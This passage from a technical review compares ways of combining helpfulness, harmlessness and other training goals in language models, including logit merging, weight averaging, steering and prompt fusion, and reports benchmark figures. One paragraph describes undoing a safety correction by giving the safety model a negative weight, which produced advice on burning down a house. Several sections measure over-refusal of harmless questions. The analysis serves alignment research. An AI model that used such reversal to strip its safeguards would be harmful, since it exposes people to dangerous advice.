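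where $z$ runs over all ways to finish the reply. $C(s)$ equals 1 if the models agree on what follows $s$, and is smaller the more they disagree.

Suppose a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model are combined with equal weight. Both begin a reply with "You" half the time, but one then gives instructions and the other recommends a doctor, so $C$ is 0.1. They begin with "Most" 40% of the time and continue similarly, so $C$ is 0.9. MOD picks "You", but under the exact formula "Most" is about seven times as likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

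The main test of MOD used three copies of Llama 2 7B, one trained for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humor. It compared MOD with averaging the three copies' parameters. The table shows the weighted score for six of the ten weightings tested. The last column shows the highest weighted score among the three original copies, calculated from their published scores.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | MOD | Averaged weights | Best single copy |
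|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 each | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

With equal weights, MOD scored 12.8% higher than weight averaging, the paper's headline result. It scored higher at seven of the ten balances and lower at the three at the bottom of the table.

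At each of the ten balances, however, one of the single copies scored higher than either combination. With equal weights it was the humor copy, which had almost the same harmlessness as MOD (0.45 against 0.50), slightly lower helpfulness (−0.11 against 0.15) and much more humor (1.64 against 0.67). This is consistent with the theory, because the formula maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and the scores leave out the penalty. A geometric mean weakens every correction, as it did earlier with toxicity and gender. A developer who wants strong corrections in the final model therefore has to train even stronger ones into each copy.

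Shi and colleagues also compared MOD with retraining on the weighted reward, using two objectives at a time. MOD did worse than retraining at balancing harmlessness with humor. It generally did better than retraining on summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the source. In a safety experiment on Alpaca-7B, it did slightly worse than MODPO.

MOD can combine models of different sizes, as long as they use the same tokens. In one test, Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With equal weights, it solved 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models alone.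 The best weights aren't obvious in advance, but trying different ones requires no training.

Choosing the balance after training also makes it easy to reverse a safety correction. Anyone who can read both models' logits could do so by giving the safety model a negative weight. When Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a safety model a weight of −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model enthusiastically recommended fuels for burning down a house.

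### Lowering the probability of risky tokens

*Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) also adjusts next-token probabilities, but it combines estimates of risk instead of complete models. It uses "rectification" narrowly, to mean lowering a token's probability in proportion to the chance that it leads to an undesired text. The idea comes from work on dead ends, which are partial texts that lead to an undesired ending with at least a set probability.

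Let $Q(s, a)$ be the expected score of the finished text if the model adds token $a$ to text $s$, where an undesired text scores −1 and any other text scores 0. $Q$ is then minus the probability of an undesired text. The rule is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q(s, a)$$

If a token leads to a threat 90% of the time, its probability may be at most 10%.

Cao and colleagues train one small network to predict a list of features $\psi(s, a)$ of the finished text, called successor features, instead of training separate networks to estimate $Q$ for threats, insults and sexual content. Each subject $j$ then needs only a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, which a simple regression provides, and $Q_j = \psi(s, a)^{\top} \mathbf{w}_j$. A developer can add or remove a subject while the model is running.

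To combine subjects, Cao and colleagues take the lowest $Q_j$ rather than the mean. Suppose a token leads to a threat 90% of the time and carries no other risk. With three subjects, the mean $Q$ is −0.3, which would allow the token a probability of up to 70%, while the minimum keeps the limit at 10%. But the minimum limits the risk for each subject separately, not the total risk. If a token has a 30% chance of leading to each of three kinds of harm, and they never occur together, it leads to some harm 90% of the time, but the rule still allows it a probability of up to 70%.

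Cao and colleagues tested combinations on GPT-2 Large with 500 prompts likely to elicit all three kinds of harm. For each prompt, they took the highest score among 25 continuations, then averaged these scores over all the prompts. Lower scores are better.

| Subjects controlled | Identity attack | Threat | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Attack | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
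| Threat | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Sexual content | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Attack and threat | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Attack and sexual content | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Threat and sexual content | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Controlling all three subjects together worked about as well on each as controlling it alone. However, controlling threats and sexual content as a pair gave worse scores on both than controlling each alone. Taking the minimum cannot loosen any limit, so it does not explain the worse scores, and Cao and colleagues do not discuss them.

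On a broader set of 10,000 toxic prompts, the method lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.66 to 0.35. An earlier version that trained a separate network for each subject reached 0.30, so sharing one set of features made the method somewhat less effective at reducing toxicity. Perplexity rose from 25.7 to 48.2 with shared features and to 52.8 with separate networks.

### Averaging weights

The weight-averaging method that Shi and colleagues used for comparison is called rewarded soups. If $\theta_i$ is the full list of weights of the model trained for attribute $i$, the combined model is

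$$\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$$

Averaging the weights produces a single ordinary model. The models being averaged must have the same architecture and start from the same weights, so that each weight has a similar role in all of them.

If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights is the same as combining their logits, but this isn't guaranteed in general. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted reward may not correspond to any average of the separate models' weights.

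Shi and colleagues also give an example of how weight averaging can fail. An attention layer multiplies two sets of weights together, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. For example, 2 × 3 and −2 × −3 both equal 6, but averaging the two versions gives 0 × 0. When they reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model, weight averaging became noticeably worse. MOD would give the same result as before because it uses only the outputs. Models trained briefly from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, which may be why averaging often works anyway.

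### Mixing data or merging models

An alternative to merging separate models is to train one model on all the data. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed UDDIA) compared these approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, with ten preference datasets.

For merging, they trained five models from each starting model. They trained three on data about one attribute each, and two on data labelled for helpfulness together with either honesty or harmlessness. For data mixing, they trained a single model on a selection from all ten datasets, chosen in one of three ways: by fixed proportions, by a reward model's scores, or by Hummer, a method that measures how much datasets conflict and limits the conflict.

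The merging methods mostly work on task vectors, the differences $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ between a trained model and the starting model. They differ in how they deal with overlap:

- **Linear methods**, including rewarded soups, average the weights or add up the task vectors.
- **Sparse methods** first discard part of each task vector. TIES keeps the largest changes, DARE and DELLA drop changes at random, and Breadcrumbs removes both the largest and the smallest.
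- **TSVM** splits each layer's change into directions by singular value decomposition, keeps the strongest, and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them.
- **RESM**, the researchers' own method, builds on TSVM. It weights each model's contribution to a layer by its unusually large changes, and varies the number of directions from layer to layer.

Eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation measured helpfulness. Honesty was the share of replies to 500 difficult questions that GPT-4 judged free of hallucination. Harmlessness was the average of the share of 1,817 harmful prompts that received safe replies and the share of 1,319 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that were answered. The overall gain is the average of the relative improvements in the three attributes. The first five columns of results are for Llama.

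| Method | Helpfulness | No hallucination | Safe replies | Harmless questions answered | Overall gain | Overall gain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5% | 91.2% | 27.0% | – | – |
| Mixed data, fixed proportions | 59.7 | 54.7% | 92.1% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Mixed data, Hummer | 60.4 | 55.6% | 92.1% | 50.1% | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Rewarded soups | 59.9 | 57.6% | 90.9% | 50.1% | 9.6% | −0.2% |
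| DELLA with TIES | 58.0 | 54.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2% | 89.4% | 67.8% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2% | 89.9% | 69.3% | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Only TSVM and RESM, two merging methods that separate overlapping changes, clearly beat the best data mixture on both models. Several other merging methods, including TIES alone (0.5%), did worse on Llama than mixing data in fixed proportions. The sparse methods were also unstable. DELLA with TIES was among the best on Llama but well behind Hummer on Mistral, and results from random dropping varied with the random seed.

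Rewarded soups may deserve to rank above Hummer on Llama. Hummer's published averages are higher than its individual scores imply, and recalculating them from those scores reduces its overall gain from 10.2% to about 8.8%, below that of rewarded soups.

On Llama, most of RESM's advantage comes from answering more harmless questions, 69% compared with Hummer's 50%. It gave slightly fewer safe replies than both Hummer and the starting model, and was slightly less helpful than Hummer. Calling the combined result a gain in harmlessness is therefore misleading. Mistral refused less to begin with, and RESM improved both its share of safe replies, from 78.1% to 84.3%, and its share of harmless questions answered, from 74.7% to 80.3%. RESM's lead over TSVM on Llama is also uncertain, because nearly two thirds of it comes from a 2-point difference in honesty, or ten questions.

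Yang, Jin and colleagues suggest why merging lagged on helpfulness. Nearly all preference data reward helpfulness to some degree, whatever their main purpose, so each task vector contains its own version of helpfulness. These versions can conflict, for example when one favors coding and another favors general knowledge.

A second experiment compared merging with DPO in three successive stages, which used data on helpfulness and honesty, then on helpfulness and harmlessness, then on helpfulness alone. The sequentially trained model gained 12.2% on Llama and 0.4% on Mistral. Training the starting model separately on each dataset and merging the results with RESM gained 14.6% and 2.8%, while merging with rewarded soups gained 10.0% and 0.3%. Here too, merging beat sequential training only with a method that handles overlap well.

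### Steering several attributes at once

Steering adds a vector to the activations to strengthen an attribute. The simplest way to steer several attributes is to add or average their vectors. Suppose that attribute $i$ improves as the activations move along its vector $v_i$. Adding all the vectors, with sum $S$, changes the reading along $v_i$ by

$$v_i \cdot S = \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} v_i \cdot v_j$$

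Vectors that point in partly opposite directions cancel some of each other's effect. Averaging also weakens vectors, leaving each of three perpendicular vectors with a third of its strength.

In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* (2024), Xiao, Wan and colleagues measured the problem on Llama 2 13B Chat. They wanted the model to correct false premises in questions, decline to state political and cultural preferences, and answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The second goal calls for more refusals and the third for fewer.

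| Method | False premises corrected | Preferences declined | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.6% | 10.8% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary steering, one goal at a time | 90.4% | 39.2% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary steering, average of three vectors | 72.6% | 5.0% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary steering, one vector from pooled data | 71.1% | 10.0% | 63.0% |
| Sparse control, one goal at a time | 89.5% | 62.5% | 96.0% |
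| Sparse control, all three | 86.1% | 53.8% | 88.5% |

Combining the ordinary vectors removed all of their benefit. Scores fell below the original model's, but only by a few points on tests of 120 to 209 questions, so this further drop may be due to chance. Cancellation alone could not have made all three goals worse, because the three changes in the formula sum to $\|S\|^2$, which is never negative.

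Sparse control avoids most of the overlap by giving each goal its own part of the network. Xiao and colleagues looked for the attention heads relevant to each goal, which are small units that move information between positions in a text. They paired a prompt such as "How to kill a python process" with a harmless-sounding version that used "stop" instead of "kill". They then replaced one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second and measured how much the final logits changed. They shifted and rescaled the activations of the heads with the largest effects to match those of the desired behavior.

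The set of attention heads for correcting false premises had only 2 heads, about 4%, in common with the other two goals. The two goals involving refusal shared 7 heads, or 14%. With ordinary steering, the overlap was over 70%.

A further test casts doubt on part of this explanation. Steering randomly chosen heads corrected 84.7% of false premises, almost as many as steering the selected heads did (85.2%). Steering random heads had hardly any effect on the other two goals, so the choice of heads clearly mattered there.

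Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, separate attributes by token instead. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes each token's activation $a$ to

$$a + \sum_t \sigma(w_t a + b_t)\, \theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the vector for attribute $t$. The factor in front of it is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to apply the vector. In "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". MAT-Steer then scales the activation back to its original length.

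Training moves the activations of undesirable replies towards those of desirable ones. It also penalises gates that open on text that is already good, gates that open too often, and vectors that are not perpendicular. In tests that removed one component at a time, removing the limit on how often gates open made the largest difference. So applying fewer corrections to each token seems to matter more than making the vectors perpendicular.

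### Routing between experts

A router avoids some conflicts by choosing which separately trained parts to use for each input. Yang, Jin and colleagues describe *H3 Fusion* (2024) as merging models aligned for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and training a router to select among them by instruction type. Unlike plain merging, this requires data to train the router.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simpler router. They trained a LoRA adapter for each attribute on Llama 3.1 8B, then either merged the adapters or used a router to select among them. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

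| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Separate adapters, merged | 53.3% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| Separate adapters with a router | 55.1% | 55.0% | 56.8% |
| One adapter trained with DPO | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| LITO, the strongest earlier steering method | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Routing beat merging on all three attributes, but a single DPO adapter did slightly better than either. In open-ended writing, GPT-4 preferred MAT-Steer's replies to those of the merged adapters in 74% of comparisons, to the router's in 69% and to DPO's in 63%. MAT-Steer's results are good evidence for applying corrections selectively but weaker evidence for separate training, because MAT-Steer trains all its vectors together, on batches that contain examples of every attribute.

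### When attributes collide

Critics of separate training object that a model trained for one attribute never learns from cases where attributes conflict. A helpfulness model learns to give full answers and a harmlessness model learns to refuse, so neither learns to give the careful answer a person would want.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which this objection is decisive. Reply A scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and reply B scores the reverse. Of the other two replies, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model trained on the first reward always gives A and the model trained on the second always gives B. If the rewards are weighted equally, the reply that scores 0.5 on both is best. But the two models would be the same whichever of the two remaining replies had those scores,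 so no method of combining the models can identify the best reply.

A KL penalty changes this, because each model then keeps some probability on every reply, in proportion to the exponential of its reward. In the earlier medicines example, with the three replies equally likely at the start and $\beta = 0.2$, the helpfulness model gives the careful answer 18% of the time and the harmlessness model gives it 27% of the time. The normalized, equally weighted geometric mean of the two models gives it 64% of the time, exactly as joint training would. Chi-squared penalties do not guarantee this match, since they can reduce a reply's probability to zero.

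The remaining difficulty is estimating very small probabilities accurately. At $\beta = 0.02$, the helpfulness model should give the careful answer about three times in ten million. The formula still works if that probability is accurate, but sampled training replies would almost never include the careful answer, so the network's estimate would be unreliable. Shi and colleagues' bound on the loss from imperfect training depends on the largest error in log-probability for any reply, including rare ones. Separate training is therefore safest when each correction is moderate, although moderate corrections become even weaker when a developer combines them.

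The formula also covers only weighted sums of separate scores. Like projection, it therefore misses combinations that no score measures, such as toxicity aimed at women. Raters who compare whole replies can take such combinations into account, and a model trained on their judgments can learn to do the same.

The experiments only partly support the objection. Joint retraining beat MOD on harmlessness and humor but generally not on summaries, and a single DPO adapter beat separate ones by a small margin. Merging beat data mixing in Yang, Jin and colleagues' experiments, but two of their five models had learned from data labelled for two attributes, so the training data probably included some collisions. This suggests that a developer who knows of a harmful combination can address it by training another model on examples of it and including that model in the product.

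## Whether the conflict lies in the goals, the prompts or the model

Training on examples where two attributes conflict helps only if a reply that satisfies both exists and the model can learn to give it. If helpfulness and harmlessness require opposite replies, any method can only produce a compromise. If the conflict comes from the training data or the limits of the network, better data or a better network can reduce it.

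### Requests with no fully satisfactory answer

Dai and colleagues use the question "How to become a serial killer" to explain why they rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Of two replies, the more complete and better organised one ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. When the purpose of a request is harm, a reply that serves that purpose better is by definition more harmful, so training cannot remove the conflict.

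For other requests, a partial answer serves both goals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about the electrical setup for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which either a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb might ask. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, gave full calculations for one wording of the question and refused another that asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the numbers, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered a circuit model without values. That helps a technician somewhat, but less than a full answer would. The remaining loss arises because the model has no information about who is asking, and reweighting the two goals cannot fix that.

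OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions. It scores each reply for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In the earlier example about medicines, the careful answer receives a reward of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while the dangerous answer and the flat refusal receive none. The careful answer would still receive the highest reward if it scored only 0.45 on each attribute, although no weighted sum would select it then. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, so a refusal that includes an explanation and suggests safe alternatives also receives some reward.

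Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

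The gain on malicious requests depends on what counts as help. In a separate automated test, the average helpfulness of safe replies to such requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model can gain two points without carrying out any part of the request. A considerate refusal is more helpful than a curt one, and just as safe, if helpfulness includes the user's wider interests. If helpfulness means only carrying out the request, neither refusal is more helpful than the other, and the conflict between helpfulness and safety remains.

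### Prompts with a single intent

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues trace the conflict to the training prompts. They sampled replies to purely dangerous requests and had a language model rate each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Over 30% of the replies got the lowest score. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 64 did not improve the scores, so the researchers conclude that the prompt limits how high any reply can score.

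That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Drawing more replies from the same model estimates the same distribution more precisely, so the share with the lowest score should stay about the same whatever its cause. The judge was also instructed not to lower a helpfulness score because the content was dangerous, so refusing a purely dangerous request scores badly almost by definition.

A training experiment by Huang and colleagues is more informative. They built preference pairs from pools of 16, 32 or 64 replies and trained on both attributes at once. Over 99% of the model's replies were harmless at every pool size, but its helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 54%. The larger pools evidently contained no better material for teaching helpfulness, although a different model might have produced some.

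Their method, MORA (multi-objective reward assimilation), rewrites the prompts so that one reply can do well on both attributes:

1. Find dangerous requests to which the model's replies average less than 3.5 for helpfulness.
2. Pair each with a random harmless request, and have a language model write four versions of a message that makes both requests in the style of an ordinary user.
3. Sample eight replies to each version. Llama Guard 3 labels each reply safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores it.
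4. Discard any version whose replies are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, choose the version with the largest gap in reward between the best safe reply and the worst unsafe one.
5. Use those two replies as the preferred and rejected replies for DPO.

One fused message asks how to get someone's legally parked car towed, then asks about the thought distortions covered in cognitive behavioral therapy. In a test case, the user asks how to balance the equation for burning methane and also how to make a bomb. The original model answered both questions. The MORA model explained step by step how to balance the equation but refused to explain how to make a bomb.

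When Huang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, MORA averaged 86.7% on the two attributes, 4.6 points above the best competing method. Most of the gain was in helpfulness, where its win rate was 79.1% against 70.1%. They also trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in sequence. The table shows how many percentage points MORA led by over OrthAlign, the strongest competitor on average. The paper's headline range of 5% to 12.4% comes from the first row.

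| Model and dataset | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | +12.4 | +5.1 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | +8.5 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | +21.2 | +6.5 | +4.1 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | +1.9 | +15.0 | +0.7 |

Every method was tested on the same unmodified benchmarks, so rewriting the training prompts did not make the tests easier. But the benchmarks never set the two goals against each other, because, as with OrthAlign, the harmlessness scores came from AdvBench and the helpfulness scores from ordinary prompts. A model could get top marks on both by refusing every AdvBench prompt and answering every ordinary one. MORA's gains therefore show that fused prompts help a model learn when to refuse, but not that a safe reply to the bomb question can be more helpful.

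The fused prompts also leave out the hardest cases. The instructions require each prompt to contain two independent requests, so a model can refuse one and answer the other. It cannot do this with the pyrotechnics question, where the same details are both useful and dangerous. Another weakness is that Llama Guard 3 both selected the training pairs and judged harmlessness in the tests, so MORA may have learned some of Llama Guard 3's mistakes.

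Some conflict remained even on these benchmarks. Training Llama 3 with MORA for helpfulness first and safety second gave a helpfulness win rate of 64.4%, compared with 73.2% in the opposite order and 77.2% after training for helpfulness alone.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) shows more directly how data can create a conflict. Crowdworkers building its harmlessness dataset picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed the model what to avoid but gave few examples of an excellent reply to a hostile user. Some of the resulting models were too focused on harmlessness to be very useful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this, and the researchers planned to collect the best possible replies in future.

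### Two objectives in one reward model

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used the same data, known as HH-RLHF, to study how the two goals interact inside a network. They turned six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, into reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. They used three random seeds per version, for a total of 54 reward models.

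The mixed reward models often did worse than the specialised ones. On eight safety tests, they picked the right reply 61% of the time, compared with 71% for the harmlessness models. On 17 helpfulness tests, they scored 50%, almost level with the helpfulness models' 51%.

But these averages don't show what the mixed models learned. XSTest contains dangerous requests and harmless ones that use similar words, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. The table shows how often each type of reward model scored the right reply higher.

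| Trained on | Dangerous requests (refusal is right) | Harmless requests (answer is right) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The specialised models preferred either answers or refusals almost regardless of the request. Only the mixed models learned to distinguish requests they should answer from requests they should refuse. The harmlessness models have the higher safety average mainly because only two of the eight tests consist of requests that the model should answer.

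A similar problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioral retention, which is the share of cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialised model got right. It was 57% on the helpfulness tests and 62% on the safety tests. But a model that always prefers refusals and one that always prefers answers would together get every XSTest case right, so low retention is weak evidence that joint training destroyed an ability.

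Differences between model sizes are better evidence that the network itself matters. The table shows each SmolLM2 model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on.

| Parameters | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

The performance drop from combining the objectives shrank from about 6 points to 1, although the goals and the data stayed the same. On XSTest, the largest mixed SmolLM2 model also did better than the smallest on dangerous requests (98% against 70%) and harmless ones (68% against 66%). GPT-2 showed no such trend, and results for its largest version varied widely between seeds.

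Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for neurons associated with each goal. They ranked neurons by their average activation on each goal's data and kept the top 10%. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on the safety tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on the helpfulness tests. Setting the helpfulness neurons to zero in the helpfulness models lowered scores on the helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised them on the safety tests by about 5. They conclude that these neurons promote one goal and often suppress the other.

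This mirrored pattern has a simpler explanation. In both types of specialised model, accuracy on all eight safety tests moved towards chance level. The harmlessness models fell from 99% to 71% on XSTest's dangerous requests and rose from 6% to 33% on its harmless ones. Weakening any strong preference for refusals would cause both changes, whether or not the neurons were suppressing a separate goal.

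The results on shared neurons are stronger evidence. About 50% of the neurons in the two lists combined appeared on both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same distribution across layers. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on the safety tests and 4.4 on the helpfulness tests. Doing the same to the neurons found on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which is too small a difference to explain the larger drops.

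Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was close to zero on the helpfulness tests but −0.50 on the safety tests, where random neurons averaged +0.38. The specialised models therefore seem to use the same neurons for opposite preferences about refusing, much like the conflict-entangled neurons that Meng and colleagues found in chat models.

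This does not prove that the network lacks capacity. Even a perfect model would have such neurons, because any model that sometimes refuses needs an internal signal for when to do so. A change in that signal that makes refusals more likely also makes answers less likely.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the trade-off disappears once model width (the length of the lists of numbers inside the network) is taken into account. In five model families, benchmark scores that had been negatively correlated became positively correlated after the researchers divided them by width. In the Pythia family, the correlation went from −0.99 to +0.96. But dividing two scores by the same number can create a positive correlation by itself. Suppose a narrow model scores 40 and 60 on two tests, and a model four times as wide scores 60 and 40. Dividing by relative width leaves the narrow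 model's scores at 40 and 60 but lowers the wide model's to 15 and 10, so both scores now fall as width increases. The SmolLM2 results are better evidence because they compare accuracy directly.

### Policies that differ between deployers

Even a network with unlimited capacity needs a definition of harm, and the right definition can depend on who deploys it. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply suitable for a creative writing assistant may break the rules in financial services. The paper's reward model takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation and scores the reply under that policy.

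To train it, the researchers kept real conversations and changed the policies. For each conversation, a language model wrote one rule that would forbid the reply and another that would allow it. The researchers added or removed these rules at random and set the label to match the resulting policy. They also trained on pairs of stricter and more lenient rules so that the score would reflect how serious a violation was.

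One test used replies that broke a single rule. With the rule in place, the reward model classified 84% of them as unsafe. Deleting the rule reduced this to 72%, and replacing it with explicit permission reduced it to 14%. Whether a reply conflicts with safety can therefore depend on the deployer's policy. The small effect of deleting the rule also shows that the model applies a default standard of safety to cases the policy doesn't cover.

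Jiang and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B under several deployers' policies, multiplying the safety reward by a helpfulness reward. They compared their reward model with two others, Llama Guard 3 and the general chat model Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the trained model's safety score, then its helpfulness score.

| Deployer | Llama Guard 3 as reward | Llama 3.1 8B as reward | Configurable reward |
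|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.62 / 4.46 | 0.92 / 3.80 | 0.77 / 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.78 / 4.28 | 0.87 / 3.49 | 0.81 / 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.71 / 4.48 | 0.87 / 3.59 | 0.80 / 4.72 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.84 / 4.53 | 0.94 / 4.12 | 0.85 / 4.89 |

The configurable reward beat Llama Guard 3 on both attributes for every deployer in the table, so part of the apparent conflict came from a reward that did not fit the policy. Compared with Llama 3.1 8B, the configurable reward produced more helpful but less safe models. Jiang and colleagues prefer their own results because they rank models by a score based on safety times helpfulness. A prosecutor's office that cared more about safety could reasonably choose the safer model.

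### How much of the conflict is avoidable

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, offer a way to separate a model's limits from a developer's choice. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. With $z$ as the inverse of the normal distribution function, they calculate

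$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

$d'$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and $c$ measures its reluctance to refuse. The researchers tested 13 models with system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) that stressed different priorities. The choice of model accounted for most of the variation in both measures. The type of prompt had a modest effect on $c$ and a much smaller one on $d'$. The average $c$ was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering.

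At a typical $d'$ of 2.35, moving from the second prompt to the first would be a compromise, raising refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 81% but also refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A model with a $d'$ of 3 and the same $c$ of 0.30 would do better on both counts, refusing 88% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. However, the measure counts every reply other than a refusal as a failure on unsafe requests, including safe partial help. The scores for the three proprietary models are also rough, because each is based on only 28 to 30 requests.

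When a model refuses a harmless question, the goals are not in conflict, since a full answer would be both helpful and safe. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning raised full refusals from 26% to 40% on a test set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The paper's own method kept them to 30%, avoiding about 70% of the increase. But full answers fell from 72% to 59% with ordinary training and to 60% with the new method, which mostly replaced full refusals with partial ones. The new method therefore avoided most of the damage only if partial refusals are useful, since it preserved hardly any more full answers than ordinary training did.

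These studies use different scales, so they do not yield one percentage for each explanation, but they do limit how much of the conflict each can account for. Some experiments, including those with SACPO and OrthAlign, measure harmlessness on dangerous requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones. One model could do well on both, so the goals need not account for any of the conflict in these experiments. Training data and the model's ability to tell requests apart must explain it. Among the SmolLM2 reward models, the network's size accounted for about five sixths of the accuracy lost by combining the goals.

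The goals themselves conflict when responses to the same dangerous request are scored for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as in the original evaluation of Safe RLHF. No training method can remove all of this conflict if helpfulness means doing what the user asked. How often it arises depends on how many such requests users make and on what the deployer's policy forbids.

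## Direct comparisons of joint and sequential training

Better prompts and larger networks can reduce the conflict between attributes in both joint and sequential training. Researchers need to run both methods on the same problem to find out which handles the remaining conflict better, but few have done so.

### What a fair test needs

A comparison of joint and sequential training should start both from the same model and use the same data, algorithm and amount of computation for each. The comparison of SACPO with Safe RLHF used different algorithms, and the UDDIA experiments did not include sequential training.

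The researcher also has to tune the strength of each correction in both arms. A joint run has a weight for each attribute and a sequence has a penalty for each stage, so one run of each may only show two different balances between the attributes. Varying the strengths and comparing the two trade-off frontiers is better. Using the same settings in both arms isn't enough, because two-stage DPO uses the result of the first stage as the reference model for the second. With the same $\beta$, it therefore aims for a larger total change than a single run on the pooled pairs.

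Sequential training should be run in both orders, because the attribute trained last can end up with an advantage, as it did with OrthAlign. The researcher should measure every attribute after every stage. Otherwise a low final score could mean that the second stage damaged the attribute or that the first stage never taught it. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

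### Plain DPO in sequence and all at once

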